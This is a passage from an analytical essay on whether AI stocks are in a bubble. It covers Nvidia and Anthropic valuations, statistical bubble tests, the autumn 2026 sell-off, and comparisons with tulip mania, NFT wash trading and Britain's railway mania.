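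Together, the two companies need almost $1.3 trillion of yearly revenue by 2036. For all companies that sell AI products and services, Damodaran assumes in his slides a combined price of $5 trillion, which he considers conservative, and a margin of 20%. On those assumptions, the companies would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years. Bain's estimate of what the data centres need is similar, at $6 trillion by 2031, although Bain started from capital spending and Damodaran from share prices.

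### Why a low multiple can mislead

Nvidia's valuation can be judged against profit it has already made. In August the company was worth more than $5 trillion, and its profit in its last fiscal year was $120.1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Its shares reached a record $243.40 on October 6, about 25 times annualised earnings, compared with about 12 times at their November low of $125.53.

A buyer at 12 times earnings gets about 8 cents of profit a year for each dollar invested. If Nvidia paid all of it out, profit growth of less than 2% a year would be enough to give a 10% return. At 25 times earnings, the buyer gets 4 cents, so profit would have to grow by 6% a year. Neither rate is demanding for a company whose sales have just doubled. If Nvidia meets its forecast of 75% growth next year and keeps its margins, the share price at its November low was less than 8 times next year's earnings.

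These calculations assume that present earnings will last. Suppose a share costs $120 and earns $10 a year, all of which is paid out to shareholders. A shortage keeps earnings at $10 for two more years. Then competitors catch up, and earnings drop to $4 and grow by 4% a year after that. The share's price is 12 times its present earnings but 30 times the $4 it earns once the shortage ends. To an investor who requires a 10% annual return, the share is worth about $72, so a buyer who thought 12 times earnings was cheap has paid two thirds too much.

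Nvidia's profit could fall much faster than its sales. Last quarter it had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, after about $9 billion in research, staff and other operating expenses. If revenue halved, gross margin fell from 74.8% to 60% and operating expenses stayed the same, operating income would drop by two thirds. Nvidia's share price at its November low would then be about 35 times earnings.

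Nvidia's accounts don't show that such a fall is coming, but several conditions for a temporary peak are present: chips are scarce, some customers may be ordering more than they need, and many customers depend on investors for money. A low multiple can therefore mean that the shares are cheap or that investors expect profit to fall. Anthropic carries the opposite risk, since it has little profit and investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

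### Tests that use the pattern of prices

Some economists look for bubbles without estimating fundamental value at all. They look for a price that speeds up as it rises, because a bubble has to keep growing to keep its owners. The best-known test comes from Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. Wang and Chen describe its basic equation, which in words is:

this month's change = constant + β × last month's level + effect of recent changes + noise

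The level is usually the logarithm of a price, so that equal percentage rises count as equal steps. A price that rises by 10% every month has a β of zero, since the size of the rise doesn't depend on the level. With a β of 0.05, each rise is about 5% larger than the one before: 10%, then 10.5%, then 11%. A β clearly above zero means explosive growth. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a period, such as ten years of monthly prices, and a shortest stretch to test. By the economists' rule of thumb, that is 21 months for ten years of data.
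2. Take one month as the end point. Estimate β for every stretch that ends there and is long enough, and divide each estimate by its margin of error.
3. Keep the highest result for that month, then move the end point forward a month and repeat.
4. Simulate thousands of price series that wander at random, with no bubble, and run the same steps on them. Find the level that only 5% of them exceed.
5. Date the start of a bubble to the month when the real series first rises above that level, and the end to the month when it falls back.

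The test must examine many overlapping stretches because a bubble that grows and bursts within ten years can look like ordinary ups and downs over the whole decade. In an earlier version, Phillips and colleagues kept the starting point fixed and applied the test to 1990s data from the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Letting the starting point move makes it easier to find several bubbles in one series.

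A positive result doesn't prove that buyers are overpaying, because fundamental value can grow explosively too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, so even a fair price might have tested positive. Wang and Chen therefore recommend testing ratios such as price to sales as well as prices, which can change the result. When Nvidia first reached a value of $5 trillion, in late October 2025, its shares cost about 39 times annualised earnings. At their record a year later, they cost 25 times. A test on the multiple would look for a rise, but it had fallen by a third even though the price was higher. Comparing two dates can't replace a proper test, and the falling multiple doesn't rule out an unsustainable peak in earnings.

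The tests can also give false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 shares at the 5% level and none is in a bubble, on average one will still test positive.

The log-periodic model, which the physicist Didier Sornette helped develop, tests for a more specific pattern. As traders copy each other, the price rises ever faster towards a critical date, swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. For example, peaks might come eight months, four months, two months and one month before that date. In the model, a crash is most likely at the critical date, but the price can also stop rising without one. The equation has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price charts that have nothing to do with bubbles, and small changes in the data can move the date. Cao and colleagues (2025) added measures of hype and sentiment to the model. Wang and Chen think this version suits AI but warn that such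 a model can fit past bubbles too closely to detect a new one.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You counted what happened to 40 industries after steep rises, and 21 crashed, which makes the odds roughly even. According to Wang and Chen, crashes were more likely when prices were volatile and companies were issuing many new shares. 2026 looks risky by that standard. SpaceX went public at close to $2 trillion, and then Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest listing on record. But investors can't use the 40-industry count to forecast a crash in Nvidia alone, because it measured whole industries.

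### Wang and Chen's five parts

Since each test can fail in its own way, Wang and Chen propose using several at once on each layer of the industry. Their framework has five parts:

| Part | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Works out how much of a company's business really depends on AI |
| Fundamentals | Estimates fundamental value under several scenarios |
| Price dynamics | Runs the explosive-growth and log-periodic tests |
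| Hype and issuance | Tracks news, searches, fund flows and share sales |
| Capital spending | Checks whether data centres can earn back their cost |

The second part produces residual exuberance, which is the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value. After Anthropic's first day of trading, its residual exuberance was 0.17 if Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion is right, or 2.5 if New Constructs' $144 billion is right. A single figure is only as reliable as the valuation behind it. Tracking the measure over time can be more useful, because a single wrong guess about profit margins can't explain a gap that keeps widening under every scenario.

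In the fourth part, hype counts as a warning only if it grows faster than the business, or if it predicts how much money companies raise better than it predicts how much they sell. An analyst then puts each layer into one of four classes. In a "buildout", cash flows plausibly support heavy investment. In a "boom", growth is uncertain but fundamentals are improving alongside prices. In "bubble risk", prices are rising faster than fundamentals and there is little evidence that the investment will pay off. A "fragile bubble" also depends on outside financing and has worsening economics.

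Wang and Chen say they present no new empirical results. They suggest using data going back to 2018 or earlier, and a statistical model to test whether their indicators predict large falls, but they don't run the model. They judged from published evidence up to May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw most risk in highly valued private model makers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. Anthropic has since published accounts showing fast growth and an operating result close to break-even. On that evidence, it fits "boom" better than "bubble risk". OpenAI, with flat sales and large losses, is closer to "bubble risk".

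### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The S&P 500 index of large US companies reached a record on October 6, when its members were worth about $70 trillion. Six weeks later they had lost roughly $8 trillion in value, according to *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | The S&P 500 and Nvidia reach records |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
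| November 17 | Nvidia reports that its revenue has doubled |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| November 20 | Nvidia falls 14%, and the S&P 500 is more than 11% below its record |
| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and its shares rise 33% |
| November 25 | Nvidia falls 3.9% |
| December 1 | The S&P 500 is about 5% below its record and Nvidia about 34% |

The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026) attributes the sell-off mainly to worries that AI won't produce enough profit to pay for the investment. The sell-off looks like a bursting bubble, but Nvidia's profit was still growing. Its annualised earnings rose by 9% between the record and the November low, from one quarterly report to the next. The entire fall came from its price-to-earnings multiple, which dropped by more than half because investors had lost confidence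 in Nvidia's future profit or wanted a higher return for the risk.

Huang's departure makes Nvidia's share price even harder to interpret. He resigned amid questions about whether Nvidia's advanced chips had gone to China in breach of US export controls, and the press reported the SEC's accounting inquiry a few days later. News like this can lower a share price even if demand for AI hasn't changed. When Huang returned, Nvidia gained about $1 trillion of market value in a day, though nobody had reported a change in chip orders. Two days later, the credit-rating firm S&P Global warned that it might cut Nvidia's rating, partly because the company depended so much on one person.

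*Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reported on November 25 that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of value since its October peak, nearly $1 trillion of it since the scandal broke. More than $1 trillion, or roughly a sixth of the company's peak value, was therefore lost before the scandal. That earlier fall is better evidence than the later one that investors had become more doubtful about AI.

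Interest rates may explain some of it too. On December 1, the US government was paying 5.05% to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again. When safe bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares. If they require 10.5% instead of 10% from a share whose payments grow by 5% a year, its fundamental value falls by 9%, even if nothing about the company has changed.

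Anthropic's shares have been just as volatile. *Fortune* reported that they fell below the $83 offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it. The company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks, although no new accounts came out in that time. By the reverse calculation, the growth needed to support its valuation rose from 25% a year to 30%. Few investors can predict Anthropic's annual growth over the next decade to within five percentage points, so large price swings are likely even without a bubble. The listing also covered only about 5% of the company's shares, so trading in a small part of them sets the value of the rest.

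### What central banks have warned about

Several official bodies commented on AI valuations during the sell-off. In a speech on November 9, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that markets may overvalue the returns on AI, profits may arrive late, and public trust may weaken (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) said that current valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to measure. This makes Nvidia's low multiple less reassuring, because its earnings from sales it helped to finance may not last.

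The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), dated November 26, came out after most of the fall. According to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), it found AI shares still somewhat highly valued. The report itself focuses more on how trouble could spread. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and finds that this makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to reach others. The International Monetary Fund's October warning about "wrong-way risk" concerned the same links between suppliers and their customers.

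AI-related borrowing is growing fast enough to explain the concern that losses could spread beyond shareholders. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies and their peers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). A fall in share prices causes losses only for shareholders, unless they borrowed to buy the shares, but a default can also cause losses for banks, insurers and pension funds.

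None of these institutions claims to know what AI shares are worth. Their job is to prepare for bad outcomes, so they have reason to warn about a crash even when they think it unlikely. Their evidence on debt is stronger than their evidence on prices, because they can see who has lent to whom. The Bank of England found that market swings had so far spread little between markets, and that the UK financial system had coped well.

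## What tulip mania and the NFT boom can show

Some tulip bulbs brought their owners real income, and the 2021 boom in digital tokens called NFTs brought revenue to companies that supplied its traders. Still, tulip bulbs in the 1630s and NFTs in 2021 are standard examples of things that people bought only to resell, so calling AI a new tulip mania implies that its prices are supported only by the prospect of resale.

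### Contracts for bulbs in the ground

Dutch traders dealt in tulip bulbs, and the most prized bulbs produced striped or flamed petals. Growers couldn't breed this pattern on purpose because a virus caused it. Seeds from a striped tulip took seven to twelve years to flower, and the flowers were plain. To get more of a striped variety, a grower had to wait for the bulb to form buds, which became new bulbs. *Tulipmania* (Garber, 1989), an economist's study of bulb prices, reports that healthy bulbs increase in number by at most 100% to 150% a year. The virus slowed this growth, so rare varieties stayed rare for years.

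Growers could dig up bulbs in June and had to replant them by September. For the rest of the year, buyers paid for bulbs that were still in the ground and that the seller would deliver later. Growers sold rare bulbs individually and priced them by weight, because a heavier bulb would produce more offspring. They sold common bulbs by the pound.

Only professional growers traded tulip bulbs until 1634, when amateurs began to join in. By the summer of 1636 traders were meeting in taverns, in groups called colleges. Buyers paid sellers "wine money" of 2.5% of the price, up to three guilders, but no deposit. Typically the buyer didn't have the cash and the seller didn't have the bulbs. They expected that on the settlement date one would just pay the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price.

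Suppose a baker with savings of 50 guilders agrees to pay 1,000 guilders for a pound of bulbs. If the market price is 1,200 on the settlement date, the seller owes him 200. If it is 600, he owes the seller 400, which he doesn't have. He can win far more than he can lose, and the seller bears the risk that the baker won't pay. Dutch edicts added to that risk by letting buyers walk away from some contracts for goods the seller didn't own, though it was unclear whether the edicts covered tulips.

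### Prices, the collapse and the settlements

Garber collected prices from auctions, notaries' records and pamphlets. The table shows prices in guilders for four tulip varieties, both at the peak and a few years later. A master craftsman earned about 300 guilders a year.

| | January 1637 | February 5, 1637 | 1642 or 1643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte Croonen (common, half a pound) | 64 | 1,668 | 37.5 |
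| English Admiral (rare, one bulb) | — | 700 | 210 |
| Admirael van der Eyck (rare, one bulb) | — | 1,345 | 220 |
| General Rotgans (rare, one bulb) | — | 805 | 138 |

The most famous tulip, Semper Augustus, reached 5,500 guilders, or about 18 years of a craftsman's wages, but it had reportedly already cost up to 2,000 guilders in the 1620s. Rare bulbs doubled or tripled in price during the boom. Common bulbs were not part of the boom until November 1636, but their prices then rose much faster. Witte Croonen, a common variety, became 26 times as expensive in about a month.

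The market collapsed in the first week of February 1637. By one account, the collapse began in a Haarlem tavern, where a seller asked 1,250 guilders for a pound of common bulbs, then 1,100, then 1,000, and got no bids. Another common variety, Switsers, lost about a third of its price between February 5 and February 9 but stayed above its late-January level. Trading and price records then almost stopped, so nobody knows how far prices fell that month.

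On February 24, 1637, delegates of the tulip traders proposed that contracts made by the end of November 1636 should remain binding, and that buyers could cancel later ones by paying 10% of the price. The authorities didn't agree. In April the provincial government of Holland suspended all the contracts. In May 1638 the city of Haarlem let buyers cancel for 3.5% of the price, and many other cities did the same. A buyer who had promised 1,668 guilders for Witte Croonen bulbs could then cancel for about 58.

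### Mackay's story and its critics

Most modern retellings go back to *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* (1841), by the Scottish journalist Charles Mackay. He described a whole nation gambling on tulips, even the chimney sweeps. He wrote that after the crash "substantial merchants were reduced almost to beggary" (quoted by Roos on History.com).

Mackay's evidence was poor. Garber found that Mackay had copied most of his account from a German history of inventions, which relied on anti-speculation pamphlets from 1637 and later. Mackay also cited prices from 60 to 200 years later to show how far the prices of rare bulbs had crashed.

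The historian Anne Goldgar searched Dutch archives for people involved in tulip mania. She reports in The Conversation that she could identify only 37 who spent more than 300 guilders on bulbs, nearly all of them wealthy merchants. She found no chain of more than five buyers for a bulb. She told Smithsonian Magazine, "I couldn't find anybody that went bankrupt". *Tulipmania*, a garden historian's essay on Oxford University's website, also describes the traders as a small, closely connected group and says the wider economy was hardly affected.

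This is the best-supported part of the revised history, because ruined merchants would have left traces in court and bankruptcy records. But a bubble can burst without ruining anyone, so the absence of ruined merchants doesn't rule one out. Goldgar also argues that buyers weren't irrational, since they were paying for something widely valued "for which the next person might pay even more". Paying a high price for that reason can still feed a bubble, even if it is rational.

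Garber argues from fundamental value that the price of a rare bulb can fall steeply without its owner losing money, because the owner gets more bulbs each year. Suppose the number of bulbs grows by half each year, and a buyer pays 1,000 guilders for one and wants a return of 10%. After a year the buyer needs 1,100 guilders but has one and a half bulbs, so a price of 733 guilders per bulb is enough. If the price keeps falling at this rate, a bulb costs 45 guilders after ten years, but the buyer has nearly 58 of them, worth about 2,600 guilders. The price per bulb has fallen by 96%, but the buyer has still earned 10% a year before the cost of growing the bulbs.

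In this example the price falls by 27% a year. Garber found that expensive tulips lost 28.5% a year in the 18th century, when there was no tulip mania, and that the three rare bulbs in the table lost 32% a year after the peak. From the small difference, he concluded that the crash took at most 16% off the price of rare bulbs. But Witte Croonen, a common bulb, must have lost about 95% in the crash, and Garber accepted that the last month of trading in common bulbs was a potential bubble.

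The economist Cochrane (2001), in *Review of Famous First Bubbles*, sided with Garber and called the usual stories mythical. *Was Tulipmania a myth?* (2007), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, found it plausible that the crash did little harm, but not that fundamentals had driven the prices. There is good reason for doubt, because Garber's three varieties are a very small sample and their later prices date from years after the crash. Garber also used hyacinths to show that steep falls are normal for bulbs, but hyacinths had their own speculative boom from 1734 to 1739, so their fall in price can't show that the tulip crash was ordinary.

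Thompson (2007), in *The tulipmania*, argued that buyers and officials turned firm contracts into options, which give the buyer a right to buy but no duty to. He proposed that the recorded prices were therefore what buyers could choose to pay later, rather than what they had to pay. If a buyer signs a firm contract to pay 1,000 guilders for a bulb worth 100, the buyer overpays by 900 guilders. If the buyer can cancel for 35 guilders, the most they can lose is 35 guilders, and they profit if the bulb is worth more than 1,000 by the summer. A buyer could therefore agree to a price of 1,000 guilders without believing the bulb was already worth that much.

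This would explain very high contract prices only if traders expected the change when they signed. Haarlem didn't set its 3.5% fee until more than a year after the crash. In December 1636, one buyer bargained for the right to cancel a 7,000-guilder purchase by paying 10% if prices fell. He would hardly have needed to bargain for this if every contract already worked that way.

Another explanation is uncertainty about supply. McClure and Thomas, in *Explaining the timing of tulipmania’s boom and bust*, point out that the final surge began in mid-November, when the bulbs had been planted, and ended in early February, when they sprouted. Until then, nobody could see how many bulbs growers had put in the ground. Once the first shoots appeared, people could see that there would be far more tulips than prices reflected. The timing fits well, and Goldgar also thinks that fear of oversupply probably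 caused the crash. But something else could have caused it that same week, and the evidence comes from only one year's planting.

Historians still disagree about why common bulb prices rose so fast, how much rare bulb prices fell in February 1637, and who was trading. Garber describes the tavern traders as people without wealth making huge bets, whereas Goldgar finds that most traders were merchants and skilled craftsmen who could bear their losses. According to the Oxford essay, prices of large bulbs rose fivefold in the last three months of 1636, faster than Garber's figures suggest. Tulip mania is therefore weak evidence for any general law about bubbles. The best evidence that it included a bubble comes from one month of trading in common bulbs, mostly by people who had promised to pay in summer.

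### What the owner of an NFT has

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry in a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers jointly maintain. The record shows which account owns the token. Some NFTs stand for useful things, such as internet domain names, but the boom was mainly in digital art and collectibles. The picture is usually stored outside the blockchain, and anyone who can view it can copy it. The buyer gets the entry and can resell it.

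NFT trading grew very fast. *NFT Wash Trading* (Von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) puts monthly sales at $12 million in September 2020 and more than $3.5 billion a year later. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that sales rose from $33 million in 2020 to $13 billion in 2021, and reached $6 billion in January 2022 alone. Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, sold an NFT of his first tweet for more than $2.9 million.

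In *NFT Bubbles*, Barbon and Ranaldo (2023) studied the 1,000 most traded collections on OpenSea, the largest marketplace, from January 2021 to September 2022. A collection is a set of tokens on a common theme, usually from the same artist. The average price of a token was about $2,000. A collection's average price at least doubled within 24 hours on 1,017 occasions, most of them between August 2021 and May 2022. About half of these run-ups ended in a crash. The median return over the next day was negative, but a few large gains made the average slightly positive.

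They adapted their method from Greenwood, Shleifer and You's study of US industries and found a similar proportion of crashes, although they counted rises within a day instead of two years. Crashes were more likely in both markets when prices had been volatile, and for NFTs also when few people owned the tokens or when traders had faked more of the sales. Experienced traders tended to buy early and sell near the top, leaving others with the losses.

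The boom in trading didn't last. Barbon and Ranaldo put all NFT sales up to February 2023 at roughly $73 billion. Subtracting the $13 billion sold in 2021 and the $6 billion sold in January 2022 leaves an average of about $4 billion a month for the next 13 months, a third less than in January. This calculation is rough because it mixes sources, and the average doesn't show how sales changed over those months.

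Barbon and Ranaldo note that NFTs produce no cash flow, which makes their fundamental value very hard to estimate. Owners who wanted to sell therefore had no income from them to rely on. It was also nearly impossible to bet that an NFT's price would fall. A trader can bet against a share by borrowing it, selling it and later buying back an identical one, but each NFT is unique. People who thought prices were too high could only avoid buying, so optimists had more influence on the price.

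### How traders sold to themselves

Some of the sales were fake. In wash trading, one person or group sells the same thing back and forth between its own accounts to make it look popular. It is easy on a blockchain, where anyone can open any number of accounts without giving a name. But the record of every sale is public, so researchers can look for the pattern. La Morgia and colleagues searched the whole history of Ethereum, the blockchain they studied, up to January 18, 2022:

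1. For each NFT, they drew a map of the accounts that had owned it, with an arrow from seller to buyer for each sale.
2. They looked for loops, in which a token returned to an account that had already sold it. About 906,000 NFTs had at least one.
3. They removed exchanges, games and automated programs, which deal with thousands of unrelated users and create loops by accident. About 305,000 NFTs were left.
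4. They removed loops in which nobody had paid anything, which left about 13,000.
5. They kept the loops that showed signs of a common owner. Either the trades cancelled out apart from fees, or the accounts had received their money from one source, or they had sent it to one place afterwards. An account that sold to itself also counted.

They confirmed 12,413 cases, worth $3.4 billion, or about a tenth of the NFT trading they examined. In most cases, two accounts passed a token back and forth. More than two thirds of the cases met at least two of the tests for a common owner, so few are likely to be false alarms.

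Other researchers got very different results:

| Source | What it covers | Suspicious share |
|---|---|---|
| von Wachter and colleagues | 52 large collections, up to November 2021 | 2% of sales |
| La Morgia and colleagues | Ethereum, up to January 18, 2022 | about 10% of trading by value |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 popular collections | 0.14% of transactions |
| Dune, a data company | NFT markets at the January 2022 peak | up to 80% of trading by value |

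Liu, Piccoli and colleagues (2023) give the lowest figure in *NFT Wash Trading Detection*. They flagged a sale when an account bought back a token within 30 days of selling it. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) cites the highest figure. Much of the gap comes from whether a study counted transactions or dollars, because a few enormous fake sales barely affect the number of transactions but can dominate the dollar total. Von Wachter and colleagues, who call their estimate a lower bound, stopped collecting data before the marketplace LooksRare opened in January 2022. La Morgia and colleagues classified 85% of trading on LooksRare as fake, compared with 0.5% on OpenSea.

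LooksRare attracted fake trades because each day it divided a fixed number of its own tokens among users in proportion to how much they had traded. In one case, two accounts sold the same NFT to each other eight times in under an hour, for a total of about $19 million. They paid roughly $390,000 in fees and received tokens worth $1.49 million, a profit of $1.1 million. Faking sales to raise an NFT's price was much riskier. About half of those who tried it and then sold the NFT lost money after fees.

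Wash trading is worse than the circular financing in the AI industry, because the fake NFT sales produced nothing, while circular financing at least delivers chips that can do useful work. Researchers caught the NFT traders by checking where the buyer's money had come from, which sales figures alone don't show. The same check is useful for AI sales.

### Suppliers who made real money

Like shovel sellers in a gold rush, NFT marketplaces made money by serving the people who were trading. They usually charged between 1% and 2.5% of the sale price. OpenSea handled more than $12.5 billion of trades in 2021, nearly all of which seem to have been real, so fees in that range would have brought it between $125 million and $310 million. LooksRare earned real fees even on fake sales. It charged 2% on the eight sales, and at that rate the $3.3 billion of fake trading on its site would have brought in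 about $66 million.

A marketplace's revenue doesn't show that what it sells has any lasting value. Suppose an NFT that pays its owner no income is sold ten times for $1,000 each time, and the marketplace takes $25 from each sale. The marketplace earns $250, and the traders together lose $250, because they have only passed the same $1,000 among themselves.

Nvidia supplied chips for the cryptocurrency boom behind NFTs. Miners run computers that verify transactions on a blockchain, and they receive new coins in return. Nvidia's gaming chips were good at mining ether, Ethereum's currency, whose price rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. According to HotHardware's *SEC Slaps NVIDIA With A $5.5M Fine*, Nvidia's gaming revenue in two quarters of that boom was 52% and then 25% higher than a year earlier.

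The SEC (2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that crypto mining drove a significant part of the growth in its gaming sales and didn't tell investors. Nvidia had said that crypto demand affected other parts of its business, which made its gaming sales look unaffected. In May 2022, Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The law firm Goodwin (2022) noted that a company's links to crypto can affect what it must disclose, even if it never sought those links.

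The omission mattered because Nvidia's sales to miners depended on the price of a coin, which could fall much faster than gamers' demand for chips. Suppose a miner buys a $400 chip that earns half a coin a month and uses $20 of electricity a month. At $200 per coin, the chip makes $80 a month after electricity and pays for itself in five months. At $40 per coin, it makes nothing, so the miner stops buying chips and may sell the old ones to gamers.

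The demand did fade. In November 2018, Nvidia forecast that revenue would drop by more than 7% in the quarter and blamed unsold chips that had piled up before mining collapsed, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*. The firm represents investors who are suing Nvidia, but the revised forecast was public. In March 2026, a federal judge allowed those investors to proceed as a group, Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026) reported. That decision doesn't settle whether Nvidia misled them.

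Nvidia later sold a separate line of chips made for mining. CoinDesk's *Nvidia Failed to Disclose Crypto Mining Revenue Impact in 2018, SEC Says* (2022) reports that revenue from these chips fell from $105 million to $24 million in the quarter to January 30, 2022. NFT trading set its record that January. Miners also bought ordinary gaming chips, so the figures don't capture all their demand. But they show that a supplier's sales can be a poor guide to a boom, because sales can soar on demand that won't last or drop while trading is still rising.

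AI chips are now a far larger business, and Nvidia tells investors much more about who buys them. In 2017, investors didn't know how many gaming chips went to cryptocurrency miners. They now know that cloud companies buy AI chips, but not how much of the computing serves customers who can pay for it from their own income.

### Who compares AI with tulips

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks AI is in a bubble but rejects the comparison with tulips. "That's not where we are", he said on CNBC in October 2025, as Windows Central reported. He compares AI instead to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, after which many internet companies failed but, in his words, "something very profound happened". According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates calls AI "the biggest technical thing ever in my lifetime"*, he expects some data centre spending to end in costly failure, but the technology to prove enormously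 valuable. That December, Kumaresan (2025), in *Bill Gates Says Some Highly Valued AI Companies May Lose*, reported his warning that some of the highly valued companies won't be worth that much.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, took a similar position the same autumn. He called AI "a kind of industrial bubble", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon's Jeff Bezos at Italian Tech Week*. Shibu (2025), in *Jeff Bezos Explains Why the AI Bubble Exists*, reports that Bezos saw overexcited investors and too much investment, but expected gigantic benefits for society even if the bubble burst. Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*, notes that Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company most associated with the boom, also sees a bubble. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, telling interviewers that real demand drives AI.

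All four have made fortunes or built companies on technology, so their faith in its benefits isn't surprising. Altman and Bezos had less reason to admit that investors were overexcited, so their admission is stronger evidence. Huang's claim about demand is true, but demand from cryptocurrency miners was also real in 2017, and it did not last.

One argument for comparing AI investment to tulip mania is that both involve large promises to pay. Tavern traders agreed to buy bulbs that nobody could deliver until summer, with money they didn't have. Anthropic has likewise promised to pay far more than it now earns, for computing that in many cases isn't available yet. But it also has large reserves and customers who pay it every month, while the tavern traders usually had neither the money nor anyone who wanted the flowers.

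### What owners receive without selling

A simple way to test the comparison is to ask what income an owner would receive if selling the asset were forbidden.

| Asset | Income without selling it | Who ultimately pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tulip bulb | New bulbs, which the owner can sell | Collectors and gardeners |
| NFT of a picture | Usually none | Nobody |
| Chip used for mining | New coins | Buyers of the coins |
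| Chip used for AI | Rent for computing | Users of AI, and investors in AI companies |
| Share in Nvidia | A claim on present profit | Buyers of chips |
| Share in Anthropic | A claim on future profit | Users of Claude |

If an NFT brings in no income and its owner doesn't care about the picture, its fundamental value is zero and its whole price is a bubble component. A buyer who pays $2,000 and wants 10% a year must find someone to pay $2,200 next year. At that rate, the price has to pass $5,000 within ten years. If buyers stop believing they can resell the token, no price is low enough for its income to make it a good investment.

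Anthropic's customers, by contrast, pay for something that they use up and can't resell. That rules out a bubble that rests on resale alone, but the company's shares could still be priced far too high. Like an NFT, a share in Anthropic pays its owner nothing for now, and its value depends on profits that may never come. Even if the shares have some fundamental value, buyers could lose most of their money. By the estimate of New Constructs, the most pessimistic of the analysts discussed earlier, a buyer at the first day's closing price would lose 92% if the price fell to fundamental value, close to the loss of about 95% on Witte Croonen bulbs.

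The test must cover every step in the chain of payments, as cryptocurrency mining shows. A mining chip passes the test when considered alone, because it earned its owner coins every month. But those coins had value mainly because other people were buying them in the hope of a higher price, so the chip's income depended on the coins' resale. Supplier profits alone are therefore no evidence of lasting demand, even when they are as large as Nvidia's.

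The supply of tulips may be a better warning for AI than their prices. If McClure and Thomas are right, traders overpaid because they couldn't see how many more bulbs growers had planted in response to high prices. The supply of AI chips is easier to see than the supply of bulbs underground, because Nvidia publishes its sales. But investors still have to guess how many data centres will open on time and how far the high prices for renting chips will fall when those centres open.

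In one respect, comparing AI investment to tulip mania understates the risk. Most tulip buyers lost little because they had never paid, and Haarlem let them cancel for 3.5% of the price. AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings, partly with borrowed money. Anthropic would owe about $31 billion even if it could cancel its $895 billion of commitments on Haarlem's terms, which its suppliers have no reason to offer.

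## What the railway and telecom booms can show

Railways and telecom networks resemble AI more than tulips or NFTs do. Both had paying customers and changed the economy, but many of their investors still lost most of their money.

### Britain's railway mania

In 1845, Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which brought in £6 million a year. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the miles Parliament approved show how quickly enthusiasm for new lines grew and died. The figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of the mania.

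| Year | Miles approved |
|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1850 | 8 |

Companies never built some of these lines, and the rest took years. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of Britain's yearly output. The government's entire budget was about £50 million. Forecasters expect capital spending of $892 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026, which is less than 3% of US output. Odlyzko notes elsewhere that nearly all the railway money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

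To earn the returns they hoped for on the planned network, railway investors needed revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. In 1852 it was £15 million. Revenue had grown by 14% a year since 1845, but the plans required 39%. Because companies built fewer lines than planned, Odlyzko thinks £30 million would have satisfied investors, which was still twice the actual revenue.

Hardly anyone compared the revenue target of £60 million with the size of the economy. It was more than 10% of national output and as much as the country paid in taxes. The $6 trillion that Bain says AI companies need by 2031 is less extreme, at about 5% of world output.

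Railway companies used professional forecasters, called traffic takers, who counted the existing traffic on roads and canals to predict a line's revenue. Their method worked very well in the 1830s but failed in the 1840s. One weakness was that counting existing traffic didn't show how many other new railways would compete for it. Forecasts by OpenAI and Anthropic could have the same flaw if both companies expect revenue from the same customers.

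In 1849, Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, originally priced at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. The railway had paid a dividend of 10%, or £5 a share, for some years. If it was still paying that when the price peaked, the shares cost 24 times their yearly dividend, which doesn't look outrageous. They still lost 83% of their peak value, and Brontë doubted there would be any dividend that half-year. Charles Darwin's main railway holding was down only about 55%.

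Railway construction continued long after investors lost their enthusiasm. In 1850, companies were still spending more than in any year before 1845, because they thought it better to finish the lines and earn a little than to abandon them and earn nothing. The owner of a half-built data centre would face the same choice, so the supply of computing could keep growing for a while after share prices fell.

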